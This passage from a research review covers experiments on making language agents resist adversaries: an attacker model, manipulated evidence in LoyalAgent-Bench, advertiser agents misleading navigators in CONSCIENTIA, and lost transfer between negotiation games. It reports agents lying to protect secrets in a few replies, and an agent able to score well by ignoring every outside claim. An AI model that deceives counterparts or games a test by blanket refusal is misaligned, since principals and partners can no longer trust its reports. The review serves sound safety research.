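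The attacker's failure to exploit Advantage Alignment is encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed. The attacker was the same 7-billion-parameter model as the defender and could send only one short message per round. In the game of Go, hardened programs withstood familiar attacks but then lost to newly trained attackers.

The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, a different open model, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text.

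### Keeping a user's secrets and ignoring bad evidence

A language agent can also lose money for its principal by revealing too much or believing the wrong people. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built LoyalAgent-Bench to measure both failures and train agents to avoid them. Its 10,298 items cover tasks such as negotiating rent, disputing a charge and choosing an investment.

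To learn to keep secrets, the agent replies to a counterpart while an opponent model reads the conversation and lists the private facts it can infer. During training, the opponent was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, whose weights stayed fixed. A judge scores the agent's progress on the task (*U*) and the share of protected information that leaked (*L*), with damaging facts weighted more heavily. The reward is *U* − 0.5*L*.

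Suppose a reply makes full progress and protects the user's move-in date (weight 1) but reveals their budget (weight 3). Then *L* is 3/4 and the reward is 0.625. A reply that says nothing useful and leaks nothing earns zero, so the agent can't win by stonewalling as it could in the $100 persuasion game.

In decision tasks, the agent chooses between options after reading a mix of sound and manipulated evidence. It gets most of its reward for picking the option that the sound evidence supports, and the rest for giving reasons based on that evidence.

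| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | not trained | 87.9% | not trained |

Training greatly reduced leakage, and all three small models made more progress on their tasks. Their decisions remained worse than those of Claude Opus 4.8. A prompt about loyalty improved Qwen3-4B's decisions more than training did, raising its decision score to 73.2%, but it barely reduced leakage.

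Huang and colleagues tested whether how well the agents protected secrets depended on the opponent used in training. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, a model the agents had never faced, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5%. Qwen3-4B also improved on PrincipalBench, a separate test of loyalty, where its rate of harming the principal fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. Its leakage rate on that test fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%.

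The evidence on manipulation is weaker, because the same process generated the training and test items. A model could learn what the generator's false evidence looks like and still believe other kinds of lies. The leakage test is also easier than it sounds, because it scores one reply at a time and its opponent starts with no private information. In the earlier game with secrets, seekers did much better when they already knew the fact and only wanted confirmation.

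### Adversaries that learn as well

In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), the adversary changes during training. On a simplified map of New York, 150 navigators try to reach their destinations without passing a billboard. They meet other navigators, who may give useful advice, and 100 advertisers, who try to send them past billboards. No agent knows which role the others have. All the agents start as Qwen3-4B.

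After each round of journeys, the researchers sorted behaviour into desirable and undesirable examples, added more examples written by a larger model, and trained both groups again. The table shows the starting point and the two most successful later generations.

| Navigators | Reached destination | Passed a billboard | Refused bad advice | Refused good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 76.0% | 93.5% | 88.2% |
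| Generation 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Generation 10 | 57.3% | 76.0% | 92.7% | 83.5% |

Generation 10 reached its destination most often but passed billboards as often as the untrained navigators. Of the 17 extra navigators who arrived, 16 had passed one on the way. Generation 8 was the safest, but it improved by only eight navigators out of 150, which could easily be chance. The generations in between were often worse than the untrained navigators.

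Refusing bad advice once did little to protect navigators over a whole journey. Of those who refused at first, 84.6% still passed a billboard later. The share was 56.6% for navigators who had one contact with an advertiser and 94.8% for those who had several. Sinha and colleagues conclude that agents need to keep to their goal through repeated manipulation.

That is plausible, but manipulation may not explain all of these visits. The untrained navigators took about nine steps and followed only about 6.5% of bad suggestions. Even if they received a bad suggestion at every step and had an independent 6.5% chance of following each, only 46% would follow at least one. The rest of those that visited a billboard may have changed their routes more gradually under the advertisers' influence, or the billboard may have been on their way. Longer journeys also give a navigator more chances both to meet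 advertisers and to pass billboards.

Each generation of navigators faced the advertisers of its own generation, so a flat score could mean that the navigators learned nothing or that they improved as fast as their opponents. Testing every generation of navigators against the same advertisers would show which happened, and testing them against a newly trained group of advertisers would show whether any improvement carries over to new opponents.

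### Skills that stay with one kind of game

Training on one game can fail to carry over to another even when nobody is hostile. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on six bargaining and scheduling games and tested each version on all six. Their method, SocialRL, has the same name as the separate role-play study described earlier. The other players in these games pursue their own goals, so the results are more about how agents handle new situations than new adversaries. The table shows four of the games, scored from 0 to 1.

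| Trained on | Craigslist prices | Marketplace prices | Calendar | Job contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Job contract | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Training on one price game helped a lot in the other, but not in the calendar task. Training on the calendar task made the model much worse at Craigslist haggling. Trained buyers apparently learned a useful habit for price negotiations more than general firmness. They opened below their target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training.

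Training a single model on the games one after another gave it an average of 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1 and below GPT-5.5's 0.708. The average was only 0.562 when the researchers reversed the main principles they had used to order the games. An agent trained to withstand adversaries in one setting may therefore need retesting after any later training, even training unrelated to adversaries.

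### What friendly partners lose

An agent can also become harder to exploit by becoming less pleasant to deal with. The trained Amazon buyer took about 84% of the value from ordinary sellers when it closed a deal, up from 24% before training. It was rewarded for doing this, and a user buying one bottle of cologne may be happy with the result, but a regular supplier might stop dealing with such a buyer. Liu and colleagues did not test repeated purchases, or whether the buyer would raise its offer for a seller who could prove that their costs were high.

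Piche and colleagues measured what happened to partners who always cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, these partners earned 37.1 points a round when playing with the Advantage Alignment agents and 49.9 when playing with each other. The agents themselves earned 44.9, so the two sides together earned about 18 points less than a pair of cooperators. In a similar game without messages, the agents earned 134 points and the cooperators earned 103, while two cooperative players could average about 128 each.

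The two failed training runs, which produced greedy agents, probably account for much of this loss. If those agents left cooperators with 17.5 points in Trust-and-Split, as ordinary greedy agents did, then agents from the other six runs left them with about 44. A successfully trained agent would then be a fairly good partner, though worse than a fully cooperative one.

For LoyalAgent-Bench, Huang and colleagues checked whether agents had started lying to protect secrets. They sampled 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. However, the decision test does not reward an agent for learning something true from the other side. It measures whether a choice rests on evidence the principal has authorised, so an agent that ignores every outside claim can get full marks, as with the simplest quiz scores.

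The New York navigators became slightly more open to good advice, but they still rejected most of it. Before training, they refused 88.2% of good suggestions and 93.5% of bad ones. By generation 10, they refused five out of six good suggestions. The gap between the two rates had grown from about 5 percentage points to 9, so they had become a little better at telling helpful strangers from advertisers.
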